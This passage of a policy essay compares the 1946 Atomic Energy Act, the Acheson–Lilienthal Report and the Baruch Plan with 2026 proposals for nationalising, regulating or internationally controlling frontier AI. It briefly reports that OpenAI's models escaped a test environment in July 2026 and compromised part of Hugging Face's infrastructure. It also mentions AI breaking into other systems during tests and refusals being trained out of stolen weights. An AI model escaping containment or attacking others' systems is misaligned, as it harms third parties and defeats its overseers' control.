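When the war ended in August 1945, the American government owned the atomic plants, the fissile material and most of the patents, but no peacetime law covered them. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* turned this wartime arrangement into a lasting state monopoly. People who want the government to own advanced AI are proposing something similar, so it matters how the monopoly worked, why Congress could create it so easily, and why Congress gave up part of it eight years later.

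### How scientists helped defeat the May–Johnson bill

Advisers to the War Department wrote the first draft of the legislation, the May–Johnson bill, with the Interim Committee, which had recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning. The bill would have created a commission with a powerful administrator, a post the president could in some circumstances have given to a military officer. Truman urged Congress to pass it on 3 October 1945, and Representative Andrew May, one of its sponsors, allowed one day of hearings, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Groves and Bush spoke in favour of the bill.

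The scientists who had built the bomb were divided over the bill. Oppenheimer, Lawrence and Fermi found it acceptable, but many of their colleagues at Chicago and Oak Ridge thought it would keep research under military control. They particularly disliked the penalties for breaking secrecy, which Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives as ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. The critics lobbied in Washington, founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, and won the support of groups such as the League of Women Voters. May gave them a second day of hearings, at which Szilard testified. Senator Arthur Vandenberg delayed the bill in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support for it.

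Szilard's petition had failed three months earlier, when the scientists could appeal only to the president, in secret. In October they could speak to the public and to hundreds of legislators, some of whom could delay a bill.

Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement bill on 20 December 1945. Groves opposed it because he thought its security rules were weak and because it gave civilians custody of the bombs. Congress added a committee through which the armed forces could take disagreements to the president, and Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946.

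The scientists won civilian control but lost much of the argument about secrecy. McMahon's bill had included a section on "Dissemination of Information", which called for officials to release technical information "with the utmost liberality". Congress replaced it with one called "Control of Information" before Truman signed the Act, according to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

### What the 1946 Act gave the government

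The Act put the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge of atomic energy. The president nominated its five full-time members and the Senate confirmed them. The AEC owned every plant capable of making enough fissile material for a bomb within a reasonable time. It also owned all fissile material in the country, including any produced later, though hospitals and laboratories could borrow small amounts. Uranium ore could stay in private hands, but nobody could transfer it after mining without a licence.

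Companies and universities continued to run the plants and laboratories under contract, as they had for Groves. The contractors had to accept frequent inspections and could not subcontract the production of fissile material without permission. The AEC could make weapons only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year, and the president could order it to hand weapons over to the armed forces.

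During the war, the government had collected patents to control the field. The Act made this mostly unnecessary by barring patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing fissile material. Congress cancelled existing patents of this kind and promised their owners compensation. Anyone who made a relevant invention had to report it to the AEC, usually within 60 days.

The Act's rules on information went furthest. "Restricted data" meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it to generate power, unless the AEC decided that publication was safe. This data was restricted as soon as it existed, without an official having to classify it, even if a physicist had worked it out alone with private money. People later called such information "born secret" for this reason. Anyone who disclosed restricted data in order to injure the United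 States could face the death penalty if a jury recommended it.

### Why Congress admitted private companies in 1954

The 1946 Act allowed the AEC to license commercial uses of atomic energy, but not those that produced fissile material. An ordinary uranium reactor makes plutonium as it runs, so the Act ruled out privately owned nuclear power stations.

Congress changed its mind about the state monopoly within eight years, although the country had no immediate need for nuclear electricity. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, explain that officials mainly feared falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. One AEC commissioner warned in 1953 that "power hungry countries" would gravitate towards the Soviet Union if it won the race to build nuclear power stations. Officials also wanted to show that atomic energy had peaceful uses, and companies complained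 that they could make no progress without access to secret data.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed companies to own reactors under licence and gave them access to much of the technical information they wanted. The government still owned the nuclear fuel and charged them to use it. Utilities responded cautiously, because reactors would cost more than coal plants and nobody could rule out a serious accident. To encourage them, the AEC offered subsidies, research in its own laboratories and seven years without fuel charges. By August 1955, five companies or groups of companies had announced plans, more than the AEC had expected. Some Democrats in Congress wanted the government to build six pilot plants itself, but their bill narrowly failed in 1956.

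The AEC now had to make weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from it. These jobs proved incompatible, and Walker and Wellock describe how the AEC lost credibility on safety by putting the first two ahead of the third. It granted a construction permit for an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie despite its own safety advisers' reservations. A government that owned an AI company would have a similar but stronger conflict, because it would be judging the safety of a product on which it had staked its own money and prestige.

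The 1954 reform also complicates the argument that a race with a rival requires a state programme. Competition with the Soviet Union was then a reason to end part of the state's monopoly, because the AEC's leaders believed private industry would build economical power stations sooner. A government facing a rival has a reason to want speed, but it still needs evidence on whether the state or private companies would be faster.

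### Aschenbrenner's prediction

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known forecast of a government takeover of AI in 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He says that his main claim is about what will happen, although he also argues that a government project is the least bad option. His reasoning has four steps:

1. AI will improve so quickly that scientists, executives and officials come to agree that superintelligence is close.
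2. They will see that superintelligence would decide which country is militarily dominant.
3. They will conclude that private companies can't protect it from spies, control it legitimately or manage its dangers in a crisis.
4. The government will therefore take charge, with some form of project under way by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner supports the first step by comparing AI with Covid-19, which few American officials took seriously until March 2020, when they shut down most of the country within weeks. He expects a frightening demonstration of AI's abilities to have the same effect. By late 2026, AI had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, but the official response was still mild. In an executive order of 2 June, the president asked companies to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review, and the September accord was also voluntary.

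The second step depends on how long a lead in AI would last, which is uncertain. The third step has the strongest support on security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what it would take to secure a national programme, says the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. Aschenbrenner argues that only the government could vet researchers thoroughly enough and physically protect the data centres. But two spies leaked the plutonium bomb's design from Los Alamos, which belonged to the government. Intelligence agencies can also help protect private companies, as they do with defence contractors.

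Aschenbrenner concedes that he isn't confident a government project would manage a crisis competently, but he thinks start-ups would do worse because competition would push them to rush.

Aschenbrenner also leaves the fourth step vague. He doesn't necessarily expect nationalisation, and suggests that AI companies might "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture, or work with the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He notes that the government never lets a private company possess a finished nuclear weapon, so his project would be unusually private for something so dangerous. The state could direct the work, but companies might keep ownership, which would give the state much less power than the AEC had.

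This vagueness makes it hard to say what would prove him wrong. During a contract dispute in early 2026, the Defense Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The act lets the president make companies accept government contracts for critical goods. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes a *Fortune* editor who thought this would have been "a sort of soft nationalization". Someone could count such a contract as an early sign of Aschenbrenner's project or as ordinary military procurement. Futurism reported that Altman, asked about nationalisation at the time, said it didn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory".

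### Whether AI is more like a bomb or like electricity

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok accepts that AI will advance as fast as Aschenbrenner expects and that armies will depend on it, but denies that a government takeover follows. He argues that armies also depend on electricity, steel, explosives, computers and the internet, and that a country that has these is far stronger than one without them. Yet private companies mostly produce them, and the government is just another customer.

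Tabarrok argues that a government can usually protect a military secret by guarding only the last few steps of production. Knowing how to generate electricity or build a jet engine doesn't allow a foreign power to build a B-2 bomber, because it would also need the blueprints and particular engineers. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government controls nearly everything from the material to the finished product. He thinks AI will be an input to thousands of products, and that a military user will have to combine it with secret data and special tools. The government could protect the data and tools and leave the rest of the industry alone.

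This is a good reply to anyone who thinks military importance alone leads to state ownership. Whether it works for AI depends on how much a military user has to add to a general model. If the user has to add very little, the model itself is the secret, and a spy who steals its weights gets most of the weapon. That already seems partly true of hacking. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Planning a military campaign probably requires much more secret information and equipment, so Tabarrok's comparison with electricity is more convincing there.

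If the most capable models are close to being weapons, the government would have a reason to guard their weights, and perhaps to decide who can use them, but it would still not need to own the companies that use AI to write contracts or design furniture.

### Calls for public ownership in 2026

In 2026 the strongest calls for public ownership came from the American left, and most were more about power and money than about a race with China. On 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in shares, on the stock of the largest AI companies. The bill would give the government power over company decisions as well as a share of the profits. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would use the voting shares to block decisions that harm the public.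 Congress would draw up a bipartisan list of candidates, the president would nominate members from it, and the Senate would confirm them.

Three days later, President Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies and called the idea "a beautiful thing". His administration already held stakes in about 20 private companies, according to an estimate cited in Fortune's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, objected that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of corporations and government and could leave the United States with a Chinese-style social credit system. He also called Sanders's proposal a "stupidity tax", according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026).

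In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue for full public ownership of the companies, but only if investors give up on them. They argue that frontier models are expensive, lose their value within months and compete with free models that are nearly as good. If investors do give up, the government should turn the companies' research divisions into national laboratories and run their computers like a public water or electricity utility. Staff would receive civil service pay, and anyone unhappy with that could leave.

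Judging by the valuations both companies were seeking in late 2026, the condition has not been met. Schneier and Sanders's argument also has an internal problem. If free models from China and elsewhere are nearly as good as the best American ones, buying two failed American companies would give the public a good laboratory but little control over AI. Losing staff over pay would also be a problem, one the AEC avoided by having contractors employ its scientists.

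Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants the government to take AI companies whatever their financial condition. Many readers took Ackerman's first column on the subject as a call for a bailout, and one pointed out that France had paid owners large sums when it nationalised industries in the 1980s. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) replied that the owners should get nothing, and suggested using the Defense Production Act to take the companies. Ackerman finds it damning that an Anthropic researcher can put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and keep building it.

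Confiscation answers the objection about bailouts, but the American constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. Even in 1946, Congress promised to pay people who lost fissile material or patents. The Defense Production Act would not obviously avoid this requirement, because forcing a company to accept a contract doesn't transfer its ownership.

### What the government already owned in 1946

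The Atomic Energy Act is a weak precedent for taking over an industry because there was hardly any industry to take over. The government had paid for the plants and was the only buyer of what they made. The Act mostly moved property from the Army to the AEC and prevented anyone else from entering the field. Congress could therefore create a complete monopoly without paying shareholders, disappointing customers or closing private factories.

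| | Atomic energy in 1946 | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the plants or data centres | The government | Private companies |
| Who pays for development | Taxpayers | Investors and customers |
| Who uses the product | The armed forces | Businesses, governments and the public |
| Who else has the technology | No other country had a bomb | Chinese developers, and anyone who has downloaded open weights |

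Taking over AI companies would cost far more than the Manhattan Project did. The $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking is more than forty times the project's cost in today's money. Sanders expects half the stock of the largest AI companies to be worth about $7 trillion, which implies that buying all their stock would cost around $14 trillion.

A government that took over the companies would also have to decide whether to keep serving their customers. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue was close to $47 billion in May 2026, about 47 times what it had been in early 2025, and that the company was on course for its first profitable quarter. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion that year, and xAI had lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. The state would have to run a global business if it kept selling AI to the public. Otherwise, taxpayers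 would have to replace the companies' revenue as well as cover their losses.

Nationalisation is still possible despite these differences. A catastrophe or a war could persuade Congress to spend trillions, and a fall in share prices would reduce the cost. But the Act isn't evidence that the American government would take a large, profitable technology away from private owners, because it didn't have to do that in 1946. When companies wanted to enter the field in 1954, Congress let them.

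The Act's other main tools would also work less well for AI. The AEC could recall fissile material from a user who broke the rules, but no agency could recall copied model weights. Researchers have already published many training methods, so a "born secret" rule would come too late for those. It might still delay the spread of new methods, but it would make it a crime for academics and small companies to discuss their own discoveries.

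### One president in place of several company heads

Aschenbrenner also favours a government project because he thinks neither a chief executive nor "a random nonprofit board" should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. Elected governments have courts, legislatures and officers who refuse illegal orders, and these have restrained military power for centuries. This is a serious argument against leaving superintelligence to companies. However, American control of nuclear weapons is a poor model of restraint, because the president can order a launch alone.

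Gibbons cites polls in which most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike, and bills in Congress that would limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. Some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a strike. If the US government took over the AI companies and copied its nuclear chain of command, the president alone would make decisions that several rival executives make now.

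The 1946 Act did little to prevent this. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, points out that the Act settled who would hold the weapons but not who could order their use. Civilian custody, which Groves had opposed, lasted only until Eisenhower's presidency, from which point the armed forces held nearly all the weapons, although they still needed the president's authority to use them. A law that nationalised AI would need to specify who owned the most capable models, who could order their use, and against whom.

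Sole authority is usually defended on the grounds that a president may have only minutes to respond to an attack. A decision to release an AI model has no such deadline, so a government or a company could easily require several people to agree to it. Sanders's seven-member commission would be one way to do this. AI systems that defend against attacks at machine speed might be an exception, but people could still take their time deciding when to switch them on.

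### Powers without ownership

A government can block a dangerous model without owning the company that made it. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a law under which independent testers would examine the most capable models, and the government could delay or stop a release that posed catastrophic risks. According to Quartz (2026), the law would cover models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in spending on AI research. Testers would check for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI research.

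Amodei went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Besides testing and evaluators inside the companies, he proposed that the government be able to block risky training and that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures would apply during a model's development, so they would also cover a company that kept its best model for its own research.

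Ackerman considers this kind of law far too weak. Under a draft bill that Anthropic supports, regulators could block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage. Ackerman describes this as permission for AI to kill up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms lawful. However, the government would have to deal with those harms after they occurred.

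The European Union already has some of these powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office as well as the public, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research, so it might not cover such tests.

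The 1954 Act combined regulation with continued government ownership of one crucial input, the fuel. Companies owned their reactors, but the government could control how they used the fuel. The nearest equivalent for AI would be for a government to own the largest data centres and rent them to developers on conditions. It could then cut off a company that ignored a safety order, without having to manage the company's research or sell its products. The US government already owned the fuel in 1954, but private companies have built most of the data centres, so a government would have to buy them or build its own.

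## International ownership: the Acheson–Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan

While Congress was deciding who would own atomic energy at home, American officials were drafting a plan to hand the dangerous parts of it to an international body. In November 1945, the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no single nation could keep a monopoly on atomic weapons. Stalin agreed in December to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The General Assembly created it in January 1946, and the American government then needed a plan to propose there.

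Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired a committee that included Bush, Conant and Groves. The committee passed the work to a board of five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity company. The other four were Oppenheimer and three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical firms. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, credit Oppenheimer with teaching the others about atomic energy and leading the drafting. After about seven weeks, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) published *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

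### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

The consultants unanimously rejected a treaty that would outlaw atomic bombs and rely on inspectors to catch cheats. They had started from that idea, which most people who thought about the problem in early 1946 favored. But a country needs much the same mines, refineries and reactors for atomic power as for bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what each government intended to do with them.

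Inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they were inspecting, because they could not look for a plant that used a process unknown to them. An agency that did no research would soon fall behind, and the consultants doubted that good scientists would want work as dreary as inspection. A single plant for separating uranium by diffusion might need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

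The consultants worried more about rivalry between countries than about any of this. If each country ran its own plants, each would suspect the others of preparing to cheat, and that suspicion would give it a reason to cheat first. They still considered inspection vital, but they wanted to remove the rivalry to make the inspectors' job manageable.

### Dangerous and safe activities

Their solution depended on uranium. Nobody could make an atomic bomb without it, rich deposits occurred only in special geological conditions, and it had few commercial uses in 1946. (Thorium could also yield bomb material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process.)

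The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, or could do so after small alterations. These problems were obtaining the raw material, producing fissile material and turning it into a weapon.

| Dangerous: only an international authority may do it | Safe: countries and companies may do it |
|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium | Using radioactive tracers in medicine and research |
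| Separating uranium-235 | Running small research reactors |
| Making and extracting plutonium | Running power reactors on "denatured" fuel |
| Research on atomic explosives | Most other research |

Denaturing meant adding another isotope to the fuel so that it could still run a reactor but would not readily explode. The consultants knew that a country could remove the added isotope, but thought this would take a lot of work. They estimated that turning the fuel from one power reactor into a few bombs would take two or three years. Groves and several scientists soon objected that denaturing was impractical, and Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the objectors were right.

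Although the physics of fission was unusually well understood by 1946, the consultants misclassified one of the most valuable activities when they separated safe activities from dangerous ones. They expected to make such mistakes and wanted the proposed international authority to keep revising the classification as knowledge changed.

### An authority that would own the mines and plants

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits, own and run the dangerous plants, and lease denatured fuel to countries that wanted reactors. It would also research atomic explosives so that it would be the first to learn of any new danger.

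International ownership would make cheating easier to detect. If only the authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to prove that a mine permitted for peaceful purposes was secretly supplying a bomb programme. The authority's engineers would also learn much about each country's reactors while visiting them to give technical advice. The consultants thought these visits would work better than formal inspection.

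The Acheson–Lilienthal Report did not expect the international authority to defend its plants against the country where they stood, since any United Nations guard would be little more than a token. Instead, the authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries so that none had a large advantage. A government that seized the plants on its territory would reveal that it was preparing for war. Other governments could then seize the plants on their own territory and be in much the same position. The plan relied on the time a country would still need to make bombs after seizing a plant.

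### How the United States would give up its monopoly

The consultants accepted that their plan might end the American monopoly sooner, although they expected other countries to catch up within five to twenty years anyway. The United States would hand over its knowledge and plants in stages. It would first reveal enough theory for other governments to understand the proposal, then share what it knew about raw materials, later about production, and last about building bombs. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped rival up to a year.

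The plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset or by any fixed date. If the effort collapsed halfway, the country would still have its plants and be better placed than any other to make atomic weapons. The consultants offered this as reassurance to Americans, but it gave the Soviet government reason for concern. The consultants regarded the timetable as a question for diplomats. They thought it might determine whether other countries accepted the plan, but not whether the plan would work.

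### What Baruch changed, and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States on the new commission, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. He presented a revised version on 14 June 1946, and Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet plan five days later.

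| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who mines uranium | The international authority | Private companies, under the authority's supervision | Each country decides |
| What happens first | The authority surveys and takes control of raw materials | The authority surveys raw materials, including Soviet ones | Countries ban atomic bombs |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | Late, on a date to be negotiated | Late | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
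| What happens to violators | Other countries may respond, alone or together | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each country punishes them under its own laws, and the veto remains |

The veto was the right of each permanent member of the Security Council, including the Soviet Union, to block the council's decisions. Baruch wanted to abolish it in atomic matters so that no violator could escape punishment, which might include an atomic attack. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this was pointless because the only serious penalty for a great power that broke the treaty would be war, and other countries could go to war without a vote. The Soviet government, outnumbered in the United Nations by American allies, relied on the veto. Baruch also stressed the issue so much in public that he left himself little room to compromise.

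The order of the steps was a more serious problem. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages: American ignorance of its research and its uranium. Baruch was asking it to disclose this information before the United States decided whether to continue with the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, since the United States could learn what it wanted and then leave.

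The Acheson–Lilienthal Report already had this problem, because it also made raw materials the authority's first job and left the bombs until late. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the Baruch Plan let the Americans go on making bombs during most of the process, and it could have asked the same about the report. Each government wanted the other to give up its main advantage first. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone knew whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some.

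In December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The abstentions amounted to a veto, since the plan was useless without Soviet participation. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for Congress, the Security Council sent the question back to the commission in March 1947, the commission admitted in May 1948 that it had reached a stalemate, and the talks stopped in November 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test.

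### Why support rose and collapsed

Surprisingly, the United States seriously considered giving up its atomic bombs when no other country had any. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this partly to fear, since many people expected the next major war to destroy whole cities. World War II had also convinced them that ordinary politics had failed. Governments were already creating other international bodies, including the United Nations, and the atomic scientists used their new fame to campaign for international control.

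Public opinion helped push Truman to commit the United States to the principle of international control in late 1945, but the public's views were inconsistent. In surveys that September, about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, while 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long. In October, 67 per cent wanted the major powers to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17 per cent supported control through the Security Council.

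In February 1946 newspapers reported that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets in Canada and the United States. Support for international control fell sharply, even among scientists, some of whom heard rumours that Congress would investigate them. Groves may have leaked the story, although Zaidi and Dafoe note that the FBI could also have done so.

Secrecy also did less visible damage by limiting debate about how soon the Soviet Union could build a bomb. Groves usually said it would need twenty years. His confidence rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's rich uranium ore, so few people could check his reasoning. Bush, Conant and Szilard expected the Soviet Union to succeed much sooner, but the project's secrecy rules had kept them from arguing the point properly. Officials who believed Groves had little reason to trade away a monopoly that seemed likely to last for decades.

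They also overestimated how many bombs they had. A military plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him the true number in 1947.

Several of the plan's most powerful backers were never committed to it. Secretary of State James Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to stop Congress from taking over atomic diplomacy. Baruch preferred no agreement to further concessions because he thought the United States would stay ahead for decades. By the middle of 1946, the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda, though the Soviets also hoped to pick up technical information. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a radical plan may need the support of hard-headed officials to become policy, but that these officials drop it quickly when circumstances change.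 Sincere supporters gave up too, and by mid-1947 Oppenheimer was asking Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks.

### Whether any version could have succeeded

Writers on the period disagree about how much the American negotiators were to blame. Wu criticises them for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. The historian Shane Maddock argues that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda from the start. On either view, a more generous offer might at least have been received better.

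Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have been enough. After August 1945, Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb, and he strongly opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Negotiators also could not have changed the fact that inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown American bombers where to find the Soviet atomic plants.

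This is the stronger case, although it depends heavily on Stalin's intentions. Another historian, Vladislav Zubok, has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. The United States never offered to give up anything substantial first, so Stalin's rejection of the Baruch Plan does not show how he would have answered such an offer. But he decided to build a bomb before any of the offers were made, so a different timetable alone is unlikely to have changed his mind.

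Some people wanted to impose the plan by force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on its nuclear facilities. But the American monopoly on atomic weapons did not give the United States the means to enforce international ownership. It had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and knew little about where Soviet atomic plants were. The American public was also tired of war, and officials feared that the Soviet army would overrun much of Europe.

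### Applying the 1946 plan to AI

Someone who wants an international body to own the most advanced AI can use the consultants' argument that rivals can't trust each other's promises and inspectors can't keep up with a fast-moving technology, so the dangerous part should be owned internationally. But nobody tried international ownership, so the precedent offers no evidence that it would work.

The consultants' plan relied on hardly anyone having an innocent reason to mine uranium. Advanced chips are scarce too, but businesses all over the world use them. An international authority could ban unregistered large data centres, so that finding one would prove a violation. But a registered data centre could still serve ordinary customers one week and train a dangerous model the next. Inspectors would again have to find out what people were doing inside lawful facilities, which the consultants thought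 they could not do reliably. The nearest equivalent to denatured fuel is a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who obtains its weights can try to train the refusals away.

Spreading facilities among countries would also give less protection with AI than with uranium plants. A government that seized a uranium plant would have needed time to make bombs, and its neighbours could have used that time to respond, but if it seized a data centre holding a finished model, it could use the model the same day. It might not need to seize anything, because a spy could copy the weights unnoticed.

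In one important way, international control should be easier to agree on for AI than it was for atomic energy in 1946. The United States then had bombs and the Soviet Union had none, so any order of steps towards international control favoured one of them. The United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, so they could make similar concessions at the same time. Zaidi and Dafoe list equal power among the conditions that would have made agreement easier in the 1940s. They also think today's great powers know more about each other, and have less sharply opposed interests, than those of the 1940s.

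But equality might not last. A country with enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack gains little from building more. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having, so each side would have a continuing reason to cheat.

### A non-proliferation agreement for chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes limiting the spread of advanced AI without creating an international owner. Countries that stayed outside a "Secure Chips Agreement" would have restricted access to the most advanced chips. Alongside the agreement, an international agency would set safeguards and monitor AI. The agreement is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and would start from the American export controls of October 2022.

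The agreement would resemble the 1946 plans in controlling a scarce input, but countries and companies would still own the chips. The countries that lead in AI would begin by denying an advantage to others rather than giving one up themselves, so a government outside the agreement could easily see it as a way to preserve their lead, much as the Soviet government saw the Baruch Plan. Offering chips to countries that join makes the bargain fairer, though the offer will matter less to a country that can make good chips itself.

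The agreement would use hardware quality to separate dangerous work from safe work. Hardware quality is easier to judge than research projects, but it is only a rough guide to danger. A hospital might want the best chips for harmless work, while someone who had an existing model's weights could misuse the model on much weaker machines.

### "AI 2040: Plan A"

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a more ambitious scenario, AI 2040's *Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four others. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and they delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The two countries also deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction", a name that suggests each could destroy the other's data centres if the deal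 failed. *Plan A* is mainly a recommendation, and its writers do not consider it the most likely future.

Plan A most closely resembles the 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report in its openness. The report argued that lasting international control required countries to share their knowledge, and that secrecy would be a constant source of fear. Plan A also resembles the report's proposal to spread nuclear plants among countries, since nobody would gain a decisive lead by breaking the agreement. But under Plan A, companies in several countries would develop AI, whereas the report would have given the dangerous work to one international owner.

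If AI companies had to publish their research, the leading ones would give up far more than the others, because they have the most unpublished work. They also could not make it secret again if the deal collapsed. The United States would have kept its plants and bombs through most of the transition proposed in 1946, so it could have withdrawn with much of its advantage. Publishing AI research in stages, in exchange for similar disclosures or inspections by China, would reduce this risk. Without such an exchange, the leading companies would be making a one-sided concession of the sort that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would make in 1946.

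Full openness partly avoids the need to separate safe from dangerous research, because inspectors who can see everything don't have to decide in advance which projects to look at. Somebody would still have to decide which training runs companies should delay and which results are too dangerous to publish. A method for building a more capable model and a method for designing a biological weapon might both count as AI research, but the case for publishing the second is much weaker.

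### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories asked the American government to support international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They were concerned that AI might soon do AI research by itself and improve faster than people could understand or control it. They wrote that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

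OpenAI had revealed the Hugging Face break-in a week earlier. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and later said companies might have to pace development. The incident may have helped build support, as fear of the bomb did in 1945, but on a far smaller scale.

The signatories of the Pacing the Frontier open letter have much in common with the atomic scientists who campaigned after the war. Pluralsight's *What’s missing from Pacing the Frontier, the open letter about AI development* noted that some compared the situation to splitting the atom or a runaway chain reaction. Their request is closer to the decision to set up Acheson's committee than to the plan that came out of it, because they proposed no international owner, timetable or penalties. Zvi Mowshowitz,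 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, supports the request and stresses that it prepares for future coordination without asking anyone to change pace now. No company or country would therefore have to give up an advantage yet.

The letter does identify a particular activity, AI research carried out by AI systems, as dangerous. Restricting only this activity would leave most uses of AI alone, much as the consultants left medicine and most research to individual countries. The boundary would be hard to enforce because the same model can fix a customer's website or improve the code that trains its successor. Inspectors would have to see how a company was using its models internally, and companies would want to protect this information from competitors and foreign governments.

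The number of signatures is also weak evidence of how much support a binding agreement would have. Employees who sincerely want tools for slowing down can still disagree about when to use them. Executives may support the tools because they are popular with the public, or because they expect their company to be ahead when the limits take effect. Baruch could support international control as long as it required no concession he thought dangerous, and the letter does not yet require a concession from any company.

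## Inspection without ownership: the International Atomic Energy Agency

After the talks on international ownership failed, governments settled for inspection alone, which the 1946 consultants had thought could not work. President Eisenhower proposed an agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, and the IAEA was founded in 1957.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

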